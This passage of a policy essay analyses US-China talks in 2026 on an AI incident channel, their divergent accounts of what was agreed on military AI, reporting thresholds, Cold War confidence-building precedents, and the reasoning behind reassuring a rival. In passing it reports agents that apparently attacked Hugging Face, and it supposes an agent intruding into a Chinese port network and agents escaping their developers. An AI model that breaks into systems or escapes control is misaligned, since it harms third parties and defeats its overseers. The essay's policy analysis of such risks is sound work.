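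The two governments revived their talks on AI around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Omitting them probably made agreement easier, but it left in place the main reason for Chinese suspicion at Geneva. Less than a week later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

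Their accounts of what they have agreed have drifted apart since Lima.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, on television: humans should always be involved in military decisions, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | The two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |

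The U.S. and Chinese texts from September differ mostly in vocabulary and otherwise match almost word for word, as the side-by-side comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference could still cause trouble in an urgent message, because a Chinese duty officer who read that an American company had lost control of an "SI" might imagine something much worse than a runaway coding agent.

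The November accounts differ in substance. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. It also raised the question of what would count as human involvement, which could mean a commander approving a whole operation once or confirming every strike.

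A vague understanding of this kind could create a new misperception. Suppose American officials remember Xi promising to keep AI from acting on its own in major operations, and a year later they see a PLA exercise in which a drone swarm seems to choose its own targets. They would think China had broken its word, while Chinese officers, whose government never recorded such a promise, would think the Americans had invented it to accuse them. If both governments had published the same sentence, as they did in 2024, they would at least be arguing about the same words.

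Bessent may also have made the understanding harder for Beijing to confirm. The University of Hong Kong page *Professor Kai QUEK* summarises an experiment that Quek and John Koo ran during the trade war. It found that Chinese leaders could reduce the public backlash against backing down by presenting it as a win, but that the effect could weaken when American leaders presented the same outcome as a win for the United States. If Xi did accept a limit on the PLA, he might have preferred to announce it himself.

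### What had changed by December 2026

Both governments kept taking contradictory steps. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had agreed to protect their AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings". On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing also opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up a plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". A Chinese official could take either the restrictions or the plan as evidence of what the United States really intends.

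In mid-November, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That arrangement depends on Bessent and He being on good terms and reachable at the same time. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

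Contacts between the two militaries had progressed further. In September, the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait met the American admiral who commands US forces in the Pacific, ending a two-year freeze in talks at that level. Defence officials met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications. From 18 to 20 November, naval and air officers met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, under the consultative agreement whose December 2020 meeting the PLA had refused to attend. The two militaries were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves.

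On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in Washington that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or trying to change its regime, though it did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. His statement contradicts what most respondents in the CISS survey believed. It is somewhat credible because Colby is known as a hawk, and hawks have little to gain at home from sounding conciliatory towards Beijing. But a greedy government could say the same thing just as easily, and the new chip rules had come out only two weeks earlier. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

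### What an incident channel needs

A government can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but usually allows them 15 days. A channel between Washington and Beijing would need reports within hours, and from companies in every US state.

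The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the imaginary case of the Fujian freight company, Washington would send a warning under Triolo's trigger when the agent entered the network, provided someone noticed, but under Chan's it might say nothing until the loading had stopped and Beijing had begun to suspect an attack.

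A low threshold would produce many messages about trivial break-ins, and each would reveal something to the rival about an American company's models or security weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. But frequent reports of minor incidents would give each side practice and a chance to check the other's messages against its own records. A government that had received accurate reports in quiet times would have some reason to believe later ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also call for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, their article for the Institute for Security and Technology.

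Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A communication channel between the two countries is most useful for accidents, since attackers will not report their own attacks. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

Above all, the other side has to believe the message. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese port stops working and Beijing thinks an American attack and an accident are equally likely. An innocent government would always deny an attack, but a guilty one would deny it nine times out of ten, so a denial lowers the chance of an attack only from 50 to 47 percent. Suppose Washington also sends the agent's activity records, with the names of victims in other countries whom Beijing can contact. If an innocent government could supply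 this eight times in ten and a guilty one could fake it one time in ten, the chance of an attack falls to about 11 percent. In this example, a telephone line alone would achieve little. To provide the stronger evidence, the company would have to keep the records, and the government would have to be willing to give them to a rival.

### What the Cold War measures did

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems and developed confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make behaviour easier to read without limiting arms. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards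 the Liberty were going to help it. Soviet officers could confirm this by watching where the aircraft went.

The closest precedent for the planned AI channel is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to maintain its own safeguards against such incidents. Both governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew where they were, so they didn't need a law requiring private firms to report incidents. The threshold for reporting was also much clearer than any available for AI.

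Later measures set numerical thresholds. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European states, the Soviet Union and the United States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops and admit inspectors from states that doubted their compliance. This removed much of the worry that a large exercise could hide an invasion. The agreement would not have covered Able Archer 83, in which staffs exchanged messages and few soldiers moved. A threshold for AI could also miss the activity that frightens the other side. For example, rules based on the size of a computer cluster would not cover a small AI agent in a port's network.

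China has been more sceptical of such measures than the Soviet Union was. Chinese officials have often objected that rules for safe encounters mainly make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. If Beijing wants those patrols to feel risky, it has a reason to keep communication poor. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the line was working.

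AI may be an easier subject than naval patrols in this respect. An agent that escapes from a Chinese company could cause as much damage as one that escapes from an American company, and neither government benefits if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, but he expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

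### Unofficial talks and a shared glossary

American and Chinese experts were discussing military AI well before their governments did. Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS, the centre behind the 2025 survey, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Its participants include former officials and retired officers, who can try out ideas and admit doubts without committing their governments. The participants from both countries have also worked out a shared glossary of AI terms.

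A shared glossary could help because governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Pentagon policy, for example, uses "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the weapons it was concerned about much more narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys an order to return would be autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. If both governments promised to ban autonomous weapons, the United States could accuse China of cheating while China believed it was keeping its promise.

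Definitions could also have helped in November 2026, when nobody explained what human involvement in a military decision meant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is only formally involved in the decision.

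Participants in the unofficial dialogue may understand each other very well and still fail to persuade anyone who orders weapons. People who spend years talking to the other side are probably less suspicious of it than their colleagues are, and scholars with moderate views of America have lost influence in China, according to MERICS. The participants can prepare wording that officials pick up when their leaders want an agreement, but they can't make the leaders want one.

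### Whether to reassure a rival that may be greedy

Unlike talks and communication channels, reassurance requires a country to give something up, because an act reassures only if a greedy state would lose something by it. Glaser observes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that deterrence is the standard response to a greedy state, but that choosing how to respond to an insecure one is harder.

People who fear that a greedy rival would exploit any concession can point to an arms-control case as well as to the 1930s. In 1969 President Nixon gave up offensive biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too, until he visited their abandoned sites in 1991. The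 Soviet scientists couldn't see that Nixon's restraint was real, so it did not reassure them. The cheating did less harm to the United States than one might expect, because American nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, by contrast, convinced most Western governments within two years that Soviet aims had changed. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Many American officials suspected a trick, and the new Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy before responding. But Western governments could count the tanks as they left, and a state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed them.

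Whether a reassuring step is worth taking depends on how likely the rival is to be a security seeker, how likely a frightened rival is to notice and believe the step, what the country gains if the step calms the rival, and what it loses if the rival is greedy. The table uses the estimates of the two officials in the worked example of Kydd's model, who put the chance that a rival was a security seeker at 0.55 and 0.23. The 40 percent chance that a frightened rival would believe the step is an assumption, and the gains and losses are invented.

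| Step | Official at 0.55 | Official at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny: gain 1, loss 0.1 | Worth it (0.22 against 0.05) | Barely worth it (0.09 against 0.08) |
| Small: gain 3, loss 1 | Worth it (0.66 against 0.45) | Not worth it (0.28 against 0.77) |
| Large: gain 6, loss 6 | Not worth it (1.32 against 2.70) | Not worth it (0.55 against 4.62) |

Even the suspicious official should take steps that would do almost no harm if the rival exploited them, such as promptly reporting an accident. The more trusting official should still refuse to make a large concession unless the rival can easily see it. If a frightened rival would believe the concession 90 percent of the time instead of 40, the trusting official's expected gain rises to 2.97, and the concession becomes worth making.

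The objection to reassurance is strongest if AI brings a decisive and permanent advantage, because a country that held back to reassure a greedy rival could not recover. It is much weaker if Fearon is right that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, since the loss would then be limited, as it was with biological weapons. Reassurance also needs some initial trust, and the Purdue students often failed to reassure each other when that trust was low.

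Supporters of firmness tend to leave out that American threats could make it harder for Beijing to back down, even if it wanted to. In 2015 Alastair Iain Johnston and Quek surveyed people in China about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose when the leader justified the concession by the harm conflict would do to China's development, or by accepting UN mediation. It fell below the starting level when the leader gave way to American military threats, especially among nationalists. The survey measured only public approval, and Chinese leaders can ignore the public more easily than American leaders can.

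A country can combine the two policies, as Colby's speech tried to do. Jackson recalls that Thomas Schelling, the economist best known for his work on threats, thought an adversary must believe it will be left in peace if it does not attack. In the deterrence model, too, a threat works only if the rival expects to be better off holding back. Chinese leaders who think the United States will try to contain them whatever they do have little reason to hold back over Taiwan.

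The hard part with AI is finding a reassuring step that the rival can see. Both governments could declare that they will not use AI to hunt for each other's missile launchers and submarines, which would address one of the fears that could provoke a first strike. But while NATO could watch Gorbachev's tanks leave Germany, a Chinese officer could not tell by looking at an American data centre whether it had stopped searching satellite images for launchers.
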